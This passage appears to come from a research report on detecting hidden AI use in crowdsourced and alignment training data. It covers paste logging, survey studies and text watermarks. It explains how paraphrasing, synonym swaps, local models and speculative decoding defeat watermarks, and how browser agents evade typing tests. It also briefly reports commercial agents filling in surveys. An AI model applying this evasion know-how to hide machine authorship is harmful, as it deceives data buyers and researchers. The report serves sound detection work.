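The studies are good evidence that undisclosed AI use in paid writing was already common by mid-2023, but they are a poor basis for guessing how common it is in any particular alignment dataset. The researchers chose summarising because it is tedious for people and easy for a language model. A worker could paste in the instructions and the abstract and get back a finished summary.

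Crowdworkers can use a language model to compare two chatbot answers and write a short reason for the choice as easily as they can use one to write a summary. Finding a subtle error in a specialist's proof was harder to delegate, at least to the models of 2023. Veselovsky and colleagues argued that AI use would spread to other kinds of tasks as models improved, since workers already had the incentive and often the technical skill. That prediction was sensible, but their experiments didn't test it.

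Working conditions also differ. Alignment projects commonly prohibit AI use, but nobody had told the workers in the baseline groups to avoid it. The groups that were directly asked not to use AI are a closer match, and their rate of AI use was 16% to 24%. The rate among alignment contractors could be lower, because they may have more to lose than a few dollars, or higher, because they spend weeks on repetitive work.

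The platform matters at least as much. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison in which the same checks flagged 8% of workers on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Nobody can repeat the first EPFL study in its original setting, because Mechanical Turk closed on September 30, 2026, according to *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2026).

The classifier would be hard to reproduce for new alignment data. EPFL had hundreds of human summaries from 2019 of the same abstracts, but a project that asks for critiques of a 2026 model's answers has no such archive. The project would have to pay people to write critiques under supervision, and it would need about 300 of these critiques with no false positives to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1%.

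The project would also need AI-written critiques from the models its workers use, and new ones whenever those models change. The AI-written text used to train the EPFL classifiers came only from OpenAI models of 2023. The training data would also need critiques of mixed authorship, because a policy like Mercor's lets workers use a chatbot to correct the grammar but not to supply the judgment. A classifier trained only on critiques written entirely by humans or entirely by AI would have no examples of the cases it must tell apart under such a policy.

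## Recording how survey answers are entered, 2025

Unlike a text classifier, a record of how people enter their answers doesn't need rebuilding whenever chatbots change, because copying a survey question and pasting in an answer looks much the same in a log whichever chatbot wrote the answer. Zane Xu and Nathan Malkin of the New Jersey Institute of Technology tested this approach on 250 paid survey participants in July and August 2025. They presented the results in *A Penny for Your Prompts* at SOUPS, a security and privacy conference, in August 2026.

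### Five groups and four rules

The survey was about privacy and delivery drones. It had both multiple-choice questions, such as how comfortable people would be if a drone filmed them in their bedroom, and open ones, such as what the operator should do with the footage. Xu and Malkin recruited adults in the United States through Prolific and Mechanical Turk, all with approval rates above 98%, and paid $1.25 for the five-minute version. A script on the page logged keystrokes, mouse activity, timing, switches to other windows, and every copy or paste, along with the text copied or pasted.

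After reading the answers and logs, they settled on rules for suspecting AI use. The rules flag a participant who did any of the following:

- copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, counting only passages of at least ten words
- pasted at least once for every open question
- pasted text with a trace of a chatbot's interface in it, such as the button label "Ask ChatGPT"
- admitted to using AI when the survey asked at the end

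The first rule does not flag people who copy their own answer into a grammar checker, since they have not copied the survey. The second is meant to flag people who show a chatbot a screenshot of the question, but it also flags anyone who runs every answer through a grammar checker and pastes it back. Xu and Malkin count such polishing as AI use because they cannot tell it apart from full generation. In the four groups that could paste, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted at least once, and the rules flagged 23%.

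| Platform | Version of the survey | Participants | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5 minutes, copy and paste disabled | 51 | At least 27.5%, by a different method |

The groups are too small to compare the three Prolific versions. With 50 people, a result of 8% is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 19%, and a result of zero with a rate as high as 7%. The request not to use AI may have worked, as it did modestly in the larger 2023 experiments on summaries, but these numbers can't confirm it.

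The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance, but the 83.7% on Mechanical Turk may not represent 41 different people cheating. On that platform, 40.8% of the participants had closely related internet addresses, and nobody on Prolific did, so a few people running many accounts could have produced a good part of the 83.7%. A developer buying data would be harmed either way, because each account submits its own answers.

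### Disabling copy and paste

The rules depend on pasting, so Xu and Malkin could not apply them to the group that was unable to paste. Instead, they read each answer and its log and judged that at least 27.5% of that group had used AI. The fall from 83.7% is therefore partly due to the change in method. The share of participants who admitted using AI is the only measure that works the same way in both groups, and it fell only from 38.8% to 31.4%, which could easily be chance.

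The block also had side effects. In this group, 29.4% gave low-quality answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. The group also had no keystroke data for 13.7% of submissions, although the data was present in every other group. Xu and Malkin suspect that these participants had altered or switched off the script on the page.

Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copy and paste enabled, while Prolific advises its customers to consider disabling it. As in the 2023 experiments, the choice is between keeping evidence of AI use and discouraging it. Xu and Malkin expect disabling copy and paste to work better on participants who mean well.

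### Clicks, speed and human readers

To see which other signals were useful, Xu and Malkin compared the 46 participants the rules had flagged with the other 153. This comparison is seriously flawed because 41 of the 46 were on Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 were on Prolific, so a difference between the groups may be due to the platform.

Several plausible signals did not clearly distinguish flagged participants from the others. Flagged participants clicked the mouse about as often (an average of 72 times, compared with 69). They also took longer to complete the survey, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six. That difference was not statistically significant, but it does not support treating fast completion as a sign of AI use, as researchers and OpenAI's reviewers commonly do.

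Window switching was only a little better. Flagged participants switched more often, as expected of people copying text from a chatbot. But a rule that picked out anyone who switched at least once per open question matched the main rules for 79.9% of participants, and a rule that picked out nobody would have matched them for 76.9%. The published scores imply that the window rule found 24 of the 46 flagged participants and wrongly picked out 18 others, who may have switched windows for other reasons.

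Two researchers also rated how likely each answer was to be AI-written. They agreed fairly well, and the rules had flagged 80% of the people the researchers suspected. They cleared 11 participants whom the rules had flagged, mostly on Mechanical Turk, and suspected 6 whom the rules had not flagged, mostly on Prolific. Those six may have retyped a chatbot's text, or they may just write carefully. Xu and Malkin think readers did this well because few people yet try to disguise AI writing.

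Flagged participants also answered some unusual questions differently. When asked whom they would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 named a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the 153 others. Such a question is easy to add, but Xu and Malkin noticed the pattern only after seeing the answers, and linked accounts could have repeated the same name.

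The result most relevant to preference labels comes from a multiple-choice question that checked whether participants had understood a paragraph. Three current chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of flagged participants did, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin suggest that the flagged participants used a chatbot for the open questions and clicked through the rest without much attention. If contractors do the same when they compare two answers, they may give a polished AI-written reason for a nearly random choice.

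### Answers of about 30 words

On a question about how drone operators should handle people's data, the median flagged answer was 31 words long and the median unflagged answer was 12. The reasons in NVIDIA's preference records are of similar length, at 10 to 50 words. Length alone is a poor test of authorship. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* found that answers in four surveys from 2021, before ChatGPT, averaged 29 to 33 words, about as long as the suspected AI answers here.

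Any check that reads the text can use only these few words. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) ran six published detectors on human answers from before 2020 and on AI-made counterparts. They measured the chance that a detector scores a random AI-made submission higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best detector for each survey scored between 0.81 and 0.93 when a model wrote the answers from the questions alone, and between 0.64 and 0.74 when a model only polished a person's own answers. When a model imitated one particular respondent throughout a survey, most scores were close to 0.5.

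Wang and colleagues improved detection by pooling all of a respondent's answers. Their method measures how many optional questions the person answered, how long the shortest answer is, how much the lengths vary and how closely the answers stick to the questions. It compares each feature with those of five respondents known to be human and scores the person on whichever feature looks most AI-like. The method raised the average score for the imitated respondents from 0.61 to 0.75. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 27.7% of them, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detector.

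A contractor who writes hundreds of reasons gives a developer much more to pool than a survey does. But some of these features would be less useful on preference data. If every comparison requires a reason within set length limits, nobody can skip the reason or give it in two words, and human answers vary less in length.

### No confirmed cases to test the rules on

Xu and Malkin did not know which participants had used AI, so they could not calculate the rules' recall or false-positive rate. The rules found every answer that Xu and Malkin had already suspected by hand, but they had written the rules after inspecting the same answers and logs that the rules then classified, so a fair test would need new participants.

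The researchers had tried to obtain confirmed cases in a pilot with 88 student volunteers, whom they randomly assigned to use AI or avoid it. Unlike online workers, the students rarely browsed other websites during the survey, and some pasted in chatbot answers several paragraphs long. A developer who tried to measure a log's accuracy this way would have the same difficulty.

The rules miss anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer. Xu and Malkin doubt that people do this, because it saves no time. That assumption is reasonable for a short opinion about drones but weaker for a critique of a difficult proof, where typing 100 words takes a few minutes and working out what is wrong might take an hour. The rules also wrongly flag people who draft their answers in a word processor. Xu and Malkin think such people are rare and suggest telling participants in advance not to do it.

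The best evidence on false positives comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), in which 211 people took a survey in person. The study's typing test checks for unusually fast or even typing, too few keystrokes, and pasting patterns that people rarely produce. It flagged none of the 211, so its false-positive rate in that setting is probably below 2%. Online, it flagged 1.5% of participants on Prolific, 37% on Mechanical Turk, and between 3.8% and 11.8% on five other platforms.

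The in-person result is encouraging, but people sitting near a research assistant have little chance to paste from their notes, so the rate for contractors at home could be higher. Zhang and colleagues designed the test to find autonomous agents, meaning AI systems that operate the browser and fill in the whole survey. They warn that it may miss people who use a chatbot to improve their own answers.

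*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that autonomous agents can pass ordinary attention checks. Logs of how answers are entered can still expose many of them. Xu and Malkin found no sign of agents in their 2025 data, so in February 2026 they ran three commercial agents through the survey. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers. Claude's entered text without producing any keyboard events, which can also reveal an agent. Google's Gemini agent declined to do the survey in all 90 runs, and Claude's declined in all 30 runs that included a request not to use AI. The agents completed 63 surveys and, when asked, reported using AI in 61 of them.

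In tests by Zhang and colleagues, only one fully autonomous agent escaped detection by the typing test, and its designer knew all the checks in advance. The agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That cost is a good reason not to expect such agents in surveys that pay so little, but it is less of a deterrent in projects that pay specialists far more per task.

### Other estimates since 2023

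Published estimates of AI use in surveys run from about 1% to nearly half, largely because researchers counted different things. The simplest method is to ask participants, as Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero did on Prolific. About two-thirds said they had never used a language model to help with open-ended survey questions, roughly a quarter said they sometimes did, and fewer than 10% said they did very frequently, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The most common reason was help with expressing their thoughts. These are shares of people who had ever used a model this way, so the share of AI-made answers could be much lower.

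Other estimates come from the text of the answers. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, GPT-3.5 classified 30.6% of answers from three surveys in 2023 and 2024 as AI-written, along with 6.2% of answers from 2021. If 6.2% is the false-positive rate and GPT-3.5 caught every AI-written answer, the estimate falls to 26%. The result depends heavily on the classifier, since GPT-4 wrongly flagged 42% of the 2021 answers.

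At the low end, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that 1% of open-ended answers in a November 2024 Pew Research Center poll of 11,114 people were probably written by AI. GPT-4o sorted most of the answers. Pew added the AI category only after people had coded the examples used to check GPT-4o's accuracy, so nobody measured how many AI answers the model missed. Mercer notes that the ones it found had a distinct style and were easy to spot, so the 1% is best read as a minimum.

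Behavioural counts depend just as much on the rule. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), Rilla, Werner and colleagues found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Xu and Malkin's stricter rules flagged only 5 of their 150 Prolific participants, about 3%. In an earlier version of their article, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), Rilla and colleagues report that 4.7% of participants in the main study tried to copy or paste although the page blocked it. Several others who had passed every check gave identical nonsensical answers.

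The largest of these cross-platform studies counted only automated respondents. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and colleagues recruited 5,200 people through ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They detected agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer on every other platform, and most of these agents looked more like scripted bots than language models. In *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Retraction Watch reports that Prolific funded the work and supplied the detection tool. In Prolific's own test, the tool identified all 125 surveys completed by agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check this, because Prolific has not let them test the tool. The low rate on Prolific is nonetheless credible, because Zhang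 and colleagues also found few suspected agents there, using tests that they published.

### Consent and privacy

Xu and Malkin's consent form told participants that the researchers would record their internet addresses, what they typed, where they clicked and how they moved the mouse. Everyone received full payment regardless of what was logged. Most of the Mechanical Turk participants pasted anyway, so a developer can probably disclose the logging and still catch careless AI use, as long as it keeps the exact rules private.

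Fair consent is harder to obtain from contractors who train AI models than from survey participants, who give up a few minutes of data and can close the page. A contractor may be logged for months and could lose the job for refusing. A full log also keeps sentences that the worker typed and then deleted, and anything pasted by accident, such as a password or a private message. On a project like OpenAI's, where contractors read real users' prompts, the log would store a second copy of whatever they copied from those conversations.

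WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends recording only the pattern of input, such as typing or pasting, and never sensitive content. It also says that methods based on internet addresses should be checked carefully against EU data protection rules. Xu and Malkin's first rule seems to require the content, because it distinguishes between text copied from the survey and text from elsewhere. But a script could make that comparison in the worker's browser and send the developer only the length of each paste and whether it matched the task. It could search for phrases such as "Ask ChatGPT" in the same way.

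Some companies collect far more data. CloudResearch records every session in its Engage survey tool and describes some of its AI checks as "surreptitious". Workers can agree to monitoring in general without knowing about each check, but their agreement means less the less they know about the checks.

Judging workers by these logs can also be unfair to those who use dictation software, translation tools or some assistive devices, which may insert whole sentences with few keystrokes. These workers could trigger the same rule on many items. The developer would need to let workers declare such tools beforehand and judge those who do by other evidence.

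A log can also clear an honest worker accused of using AI. A record of ten minutes of typing, with pauses and corrections, is a better defence than an argument about style, though it can't rule out that the worker read a chatbot's opinion first. Workers can use this defence only if the company shows them their logs and keeps the logs until the appeal period ends.

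## Text watermarks in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now watermark at least some of their text. A log of pasting misses a worker who retypes a chatbot's answer from a phone, but any watermark survives because the words stay the same. A watermark check is also fairer than an AI-text detector, because an honest worker whose prose resembles a chatbot's is no more likely than anyone else to trigger it. But the check needs more text than most written reasons contain, and few companies that buy alignment data can run the watermark detectors.

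### A pattern in word choice

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a program called a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark changes how the sampler picks.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes the version that is easiest to follow. Before each token, a function of a secret key and the preceding text splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random and changes at every step, so a word may be green in one sentence and red in the next. The sampler then makes green tokens somewhat more likely.

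The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the key to recompute the split at each step and counts the green tokens. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary, T the number of tokens and g the number of green ones, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator of the z-score is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in text written without the key. Flagging all text with z above 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%, and raising the threshold to 4 lowers it to about 3 in 100,000.

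Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and that, on average, 65% of the tokens in a marked passage are green. An average marked passage of 200 tokens then has 130 green tokens, where chance would give 100, so z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. At 40 tokens, it has 26 where chance would give 20, and z is only 1.9, too low for the 1% threshold. Because the count varies between passages, about 30% of marked 40-token passages would still exceed the threshold, compared with about 98% of marked 200-token passages.

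Forty tokens are about 30 words of English, a typical length for a written reason in preference data.

A watermark's false-positive rate can be calculated, whereas the makers of an AI-text detector have to measure theirs on human writing. People who don't know the key cannot favour green tokens, however formal or repetitive their style. Goedecke (2026) argues in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that a person is far more likely to accidentally write like Claude than to reproduce a watermark. False flags should therefore be spread almost at random among workers, rather than repeatedly hitting the same one.

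### Why predictable text carries less signal

Kirchenbauer and colleagues give two examples of text that is hard to watermark: "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and the opening of a standard loop in computer code. After the first few tokens, each has only one likely continuation. A person and a model would produce the same tokens, so no test could tell which of them wrote the text.

The signal fades when the next token is predictable. To raise the chance of a green token from 50% to 65%, as in the numbers above, the sampler has to multiply the odds of green tokens by 1.86. If a red token has a 99% probability of coming next, the same multiplication raises the combined chance of all the green alternatives from 1% to only 1.8%.

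Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica* as an example. Only one word is correct after "Principia", so the watermark has no choice of words to influence. For the same reason, code is less watermarked than ordinary prose, though its comments can contain some of the watermark.

Watermarks are harder to detect in exact material such as code, proofs and factual corrections, which is also some of the most expensive data developers buy. An expert's correction of an equation would be harder to check for a watermark than a chatty opinion about which answer is friendlier.

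### SynthID-Text and textGrain

A green list changes the model's token probabilities, which can make the writing slightly worse. The companies' own schemes are designed to be distortion-free, meaning that, averaged over all possible keys, each token keeps the probability the model gave it. The key only replaces the ordinary random numbers used to pick the next token.

Google DeepMind published its scheme, SynthID-Text, in 2024. Gemini uses it, and Claude uses a version of it. The sampler draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them. In each round, it uses the key and the preceding tokens to give every remaining candidate a new score, and the higher score wins each pairing. The model outputs the final winner. To check a text, the detector recomputes the token scores and tests whether they are higher than expected by chance.

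A single round with two candidates shows why this works. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, and the key gives "overcast" a score of 1 and "grey" a score of 0. "Grey" can win only if the sampler draws it twice, so "overcast" comes out 75% of the time. In another context the scores are just as likely to be reversed, so each word's average across contexts stays at 50%. If one word has a probability of 99%, both candidates are the same about 98% of the time, and in those cases the tournament has no effect.

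Google tested the scheme on live Gemini traffic and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on October 5, 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. According to the summary of that page in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), textGrain adds a statistical signal to word choices and inserts no special characters.

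Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) describe the mathematics in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. The key sorts the vocabulary into blocks and gives each block a random score, and the sampler then favours tokens in high-scoring blocks. An entropy budget limits how strongly the sampler can favour them by capping the fraction of entropy, the uncertainty about the next token, that the key may remove.

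*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan Xiaoli 樊晓丽, 2026) reports an example that Xiang Li, textGrain's first author, gave in an interview with *China Science Daily*. A model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half the keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. An even choice has one bit of entropy and a 70–30 choice has 0.88 bits, so in this example the key removes about 12% of the entropy in the model's choice.

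*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, proves that no distortion-free scheme can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes from the choice of that token. A provider can make its watermark easier to detect only by making repeated answers to the same prompt more alike.

### Detection rates before and after editing

With a target false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Rijo reports that OpenAI called detection rates "substantially lower" for less flexible content, such as mathematics.

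Editing reduces detection much more. According to Fan, in OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, detection fell from 92% without edits to 66% after 10% of the tokens were swapped for synonyms, and to 17% after 25% were swapped.

The detection rate falls steeply because each token's score depends on the tokens just before it. In Sander and colleagues' example, the key uses the previous three tokens, so a score survives only if four tokens in a row are unchanged. After random changes to a quarter of the text, 0.75⁴, or 32%, of the scores survive. Catching a passage 92% of the time at the 1% threshold requires an expected z of about 3.7. Keeping only 32% of that leaves about 1.2, at which a passage would exceed the threshold about one time in eight. OpenAI's 17% is close to this, so lost context probably explains most of the drop.

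The table applies these detection rates to the earlier case of 10,000 items, 30% AI-made, using the usual formula for residual contamination and a false-positive rate of 1%. The last column assumes that only half of the workers' AI text carries a watermark the buyer can check.

| Tokens replaced | Recall on marked text | AI share left if all AI text is marked | AI share left if half is marked |
|---|---|---|---|
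| None | 92% | 3% | 19% |
| 10% | 66% | 13% | 22% |
| 25% | 17% | 26% | 28% |

If workers change a quarter of the tokens, filtering lowers contamination only from 30% to 26% and discards 70 human-written items. If they leave the text unedited but half of them use an unmarked model, filtering still leaves contamination at 19%. Better detectors can't lower that figure, because the unmarked model's text has no watermark to detect.

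Goedecke points out that a small model running on a laptop can paraphrase a passage without adding a watermark, so contractors who want to hide AI use don't need to swap synonyms by hand. Li expects watermarks to work mainly against people who copy and paste without changing anything. Many workers probably do this, judging by the pasted answers in Xu and Malkin's survey.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain is harder to detect after heavy editing than some older schemes, including Gumbel-max, in which the key alone determines each token. Suppose a fraction n^−p of a text's n tokens keep the watermark, and the model's uncertainty about each token (one minus the probability of the most likely token) is n^−q. As n grows, detecting textGrain requires p + q < 1/2, while detecting Gumbel-max requires only 2p + q < 1.

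For a text of 10,000 tokens in which the most likely token always has a probability of 90%, q is 1/4. Ignoring constant factors, textGrain then needs at least 10% of the tokens to keep their mark, and Gumbel-max needs about 3%. The result is about very long texts, so it matters more for checks on a worker's whole output than for a single critique. It also comes from a detail of textGrain's construction rather than from the entropy budget, so OpenAI could probably lower textGrain's threshold without making answers less varied.

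### Faster generation and rival tests

Providers can also weaken their own watermarks by speeding up their models. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, replacing any that don't fit. The replacement tokens are hard to watermark with the same key without distorting the text or slowing generation.

Sander and colleagues measured the effect of speculative decoding on Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, SynthID-Text and textGrain each detected 89% of 200-token answers under ordinary generation. With speculative decoding, detection fell to 50% for SynthID-Text and 67% for textGrain. TextSeal2, which Meta designed for this problem, fell only from 91% to 89%. OpenAI's own method for speculative decoding kept textGrain at 84%, but produced about 5% fewer tokens per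 round.

Each company's tests favour its own scheme. OpenAI found that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the alternatives it tried. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by Mistral on December 2, 2026, reports that the company's watermark beat SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2, catching 91–95% of 256-token answers at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. These rankings are weak evidence about which scheme is best, but the tests consistently show that a good one can catch about nine in ten unedited answers of 200 tokens or more in a laboratory. None of the tests covered 30-word reasons.

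### The European rules

The push to mark text comes from Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply.

The European Commission published a code of practice on June 10 that sets out how companies can comply. According to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, companies that sign must mark content, make the marks as hard to remove as they can, and offer a way to detect it. Their methods should be reliable, hold up under varied conditions and work across different systems. About 190 organisations had signed by August, according to Anthropic, a signatory. ACS's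 *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* lists Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among the other signatories.

The rules exempt very short text, which would include most written reasons in preference data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, put the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. A provider could therefore leave a 40-word reason unmarked without breaking the code. If a worker asked for a long comparison and pasted in two sentences of it, those sentences would come from marked text but would be too short to test reliably.

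Article 50 doesn't require the worker to disclose anything here. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, explains that the law separates providers, who build the systems, from deployers, who use them to create and publish content. The code's section for deployers covers deepfakes and published text, and a critique in a private training set is neither. Any ban on using a chatbot for such work still has to come from the worker's contract.

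### Which text carries a mark

| Source of the text | When it carries a watermark |
|---|---|
| Claude | Worldwide, in Anthropic's apps, through its API and through cloud partners |
| ChatGPT and Codex | For eligible users in the EU, under a rollout announced in October 2026 |
| OpenAI's API | In any country, for select models, if the customer switches it on |
| Gemini | Google marks most of the text its AI generates |
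| Open-weight models | Only if whoever runs the model adds a watermark |

Claude's watermark has the broadest coverage of any that a contractor is likely to encounter. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 supported models, including several from before August 2026. Six of the older models may not mark text reliably if the user changes sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region.

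OpenAI took the opposite approach and said it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch". This leaves a large gap in watermark coverage of alignment data. Many data workers are in the United States, Kenya or the Philippines, and a contractor there who pastes from ChatGPT submits unmarked text by default, even on a project that trains ChatGPT.

Regional settings can't ensure that text from open-weight models is watermarked. This kind of watermark is in the sampler, not in the model's weights, so people who run the model themselves can avoid it by using an ordinary sampler. Companies that host open-weight models for European customers have to comply with Article 50, and Goedecke expects them to add a SynthID-style sampler. But the rule doesn't apply to a model that a worker runs on their own computer.

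Chinese law also requires labels on AI-generated content, but it relies partly on information attached to the file. Fan notes that these file-based labels are easily lost when someone copies or converts the file. A worker who pastes text into a task form sends no file, so the label would not reach the developer.

### What a data buyer can check

A data buyer can't look for a watermark without the provider's key or access to its detector. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, explains that under the code, the detector should be a public specification, software or an online service that is "free of charge to users". But OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access to their detectors.

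OpenAI accepts applications to use its detector from researchers and expert organisations, and decides case by case. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and nothing about the user or the conversation. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations. Some companies can also use it if they need to check the marks on their own Claude output to meet legal obligations. A data-labelling company that wants to screen its contractors doesn't fit either description, though Anthropic says it plans to expand access.

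The restrictions make sense because a dishonest worker with access to an open detector could reword a passage and test it again until the mark disappeared. OpenAI also cites the risk of missed marks and false positives. But under these restrictions, a university researcher may be able to study AI use in a dataset while the company that paid for the dataset cannot.

The laboratories are better placed because each holds the key to its own watermark. OpenAI could check its contractors' critiques for textGrain, and Anthropic could check submissions for Claude's watermark. Neither company can detect the other's watermark, so a contractor could avoid the check by using a rival's chatbot. Sending the critiques to the rival for testing could disclose confidential prompts and unreleased models' answers.

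A buyer who gained access to several detectors would have to allow for their combined errors. Three independent checks, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would wrongly flag about 3% of human work. Text that passed all three could still be AI-written, because it could come from a model that doesn't watermark its output or be edited too heavily for the watermark to be detected.

Because written reasons are short, the best way to test them is to combine many from the same worker. If a worker copied half of 20 reasons from the same watermarked chatbot, and each was 40 tokens long, the combined text would have 800 tokens, 57.5% of them green. In the green-list example, that gives z = 4.2, as strong as the evidence from one fully marked 200-token passage. Joining the reasons would spoil only the first few scores in each one, where the key would be applied to the wrong preceding words. The result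 would show which worker to investigate, but not which reasons to remove.

With access to the scores themselves, a developer could estimate AI use in a whole dataset even more precisely. Suppose 10,000 reasons contain 400,000 tokens, of which 50.75% are green. Marked text is 65% green and other text is 50% green, so marked text makes up 0.75/15, or 5%, of the total. Sampling error would shift this estimate by only about one percentage point either way. The estimate covers just one provider's marked text, and edits would make it too low.

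TextSeal2 could let buyers run such tests themselves. It merges two keys into one watermark, and the provider can publish one key and keep the other secret. Anyone can then run a test with the public key, though this weaker test would need roughly twice as much text for the same confidence. Dishonest workers could also check their own text with the public key, but the provider could still run the test with both keys in disputed cases.

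### When honest work carries a mark

Critiques often quote the AI-written answers they criticise. If an answer is watermarked, the quoted text brings the watermark into the critique.

A 200-token critique that includes 80 tokens quoted from a marked answer would have about 52 green tokens in the quotations and 60 in the rest. The total of 112 gives a z of 1.7, which is below the 1% threshold, but testing ten such critiques together raises z to 5.4. A careful rater who always quotes the faulty sentence would then look like someone who regularly uses a chatbot, and testing more of the rater's work would strengthen the false evidence.

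The developer can mostly avoid this error because it already has the answers. Before testing a critique, it can remove any run of several words that also appears in an answer. It can also prevent the error by generating the answers through OpenAI's API with the watermark off. Claude has no such option, so a critique of Claude's answers always needs the first method.

Neither watermarks nor detectors help if the task is to improve an AI-written answer, as it was for the HelpSteer3 annotators who edited answers. An annotator who edits without using a chatbot still keeps much of the original wording, and therefore much of its watermark. A detector can't show whether a person or another chatbot made the changes.

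Language help raises a similar problem, depending on the kind of help. Claude's watermark attaches only to words that Claude chooses. If a rater writes a critique and asks Claude to correct the grammar, nearly all the words remain the rater's, and the watermark may be too faint to detect. If the rater writes in Swahili and asks for an English translation, Claude chooses every word, so the whole critique is watermarked even though the judgment is entirely the rater's.

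This suits policies such as Mercor's quite well for grammar help, which they allow, but badly for translation. Li, the textGrain researcher, told *China Science Daily* that current watermarks cannot distinguish AI-written text from human-written text that AI polished, because they measure only the link between the words and the key. Developers who hire raters in many countries should therefore ask about translation before treating a watermark as evidence of cheating.

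### Traces in a trained model

A model trained on watermarked text can pick up detectable traces of the watermark. In 2024, Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on instruction data that came partly from a watermarked model. With access to the trained model's weights, they could detect the watermark's influence with a p-value below 0.00001, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Meta's researchers later found that a model trained on text watermarked with TextSeal, the predecessor of TextSeal2, also picks up the mark.

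The trace forms because the watermark key favours the same continuations each time a given three-token sequence appears. These preferences cancel out over the whole text, but a model trained on many occurrences of a common sequence learns a slight preference for the continuations the key favoured after it.

A tester can find the trace by giving the trained model many different contexts, recording its most likely next token in each, and counting the green ones. This test can detect a very small bias. If the most likely token is green in 51% of 100,000 distinct contexts, z is 6.3.

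For a developer worried about its contractors, such a test comes late and cannot identify the items or workers responsible. The result is also hard to interpret, because most developers now deliberately train on AI-written demonstrations, which would leave the same trace. The test is more informative for a model trained only on supposedly human text, such as one that learns to write critiques. A reward model trained on choices that workers copied from an AI would show no such trace, because a choice carries no watermark.

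The trace could also lead a competitor to accuse a developer of copying its model. Anthropic or OpenAI could find its own mark in a rival's open-weight model even if the rival had forbidden its contractors to use chatbots. The company could not tell from the trace alone whether the rival had copied its model on purpose or had paid contractors who pasted in the model's answers.

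## An AI-text detector at NeurIPS 2026

An AI-text detector needs no key from a model's provider, so a data buyer can run one on text from any chatbot. In 2026, the organisers of the position paper track at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used a commercial detector called Pangram to enforce a rule that people must write their own papers. They decided to reject 178 submissions and asked for evidence that another 123 had complied. The best detectors now almost never flag human writing as AI-written in documents as long as a paper, but a 30-word reason in a preference record is far too short for them to judge reliably.

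### Predictability scores and trained classifiers

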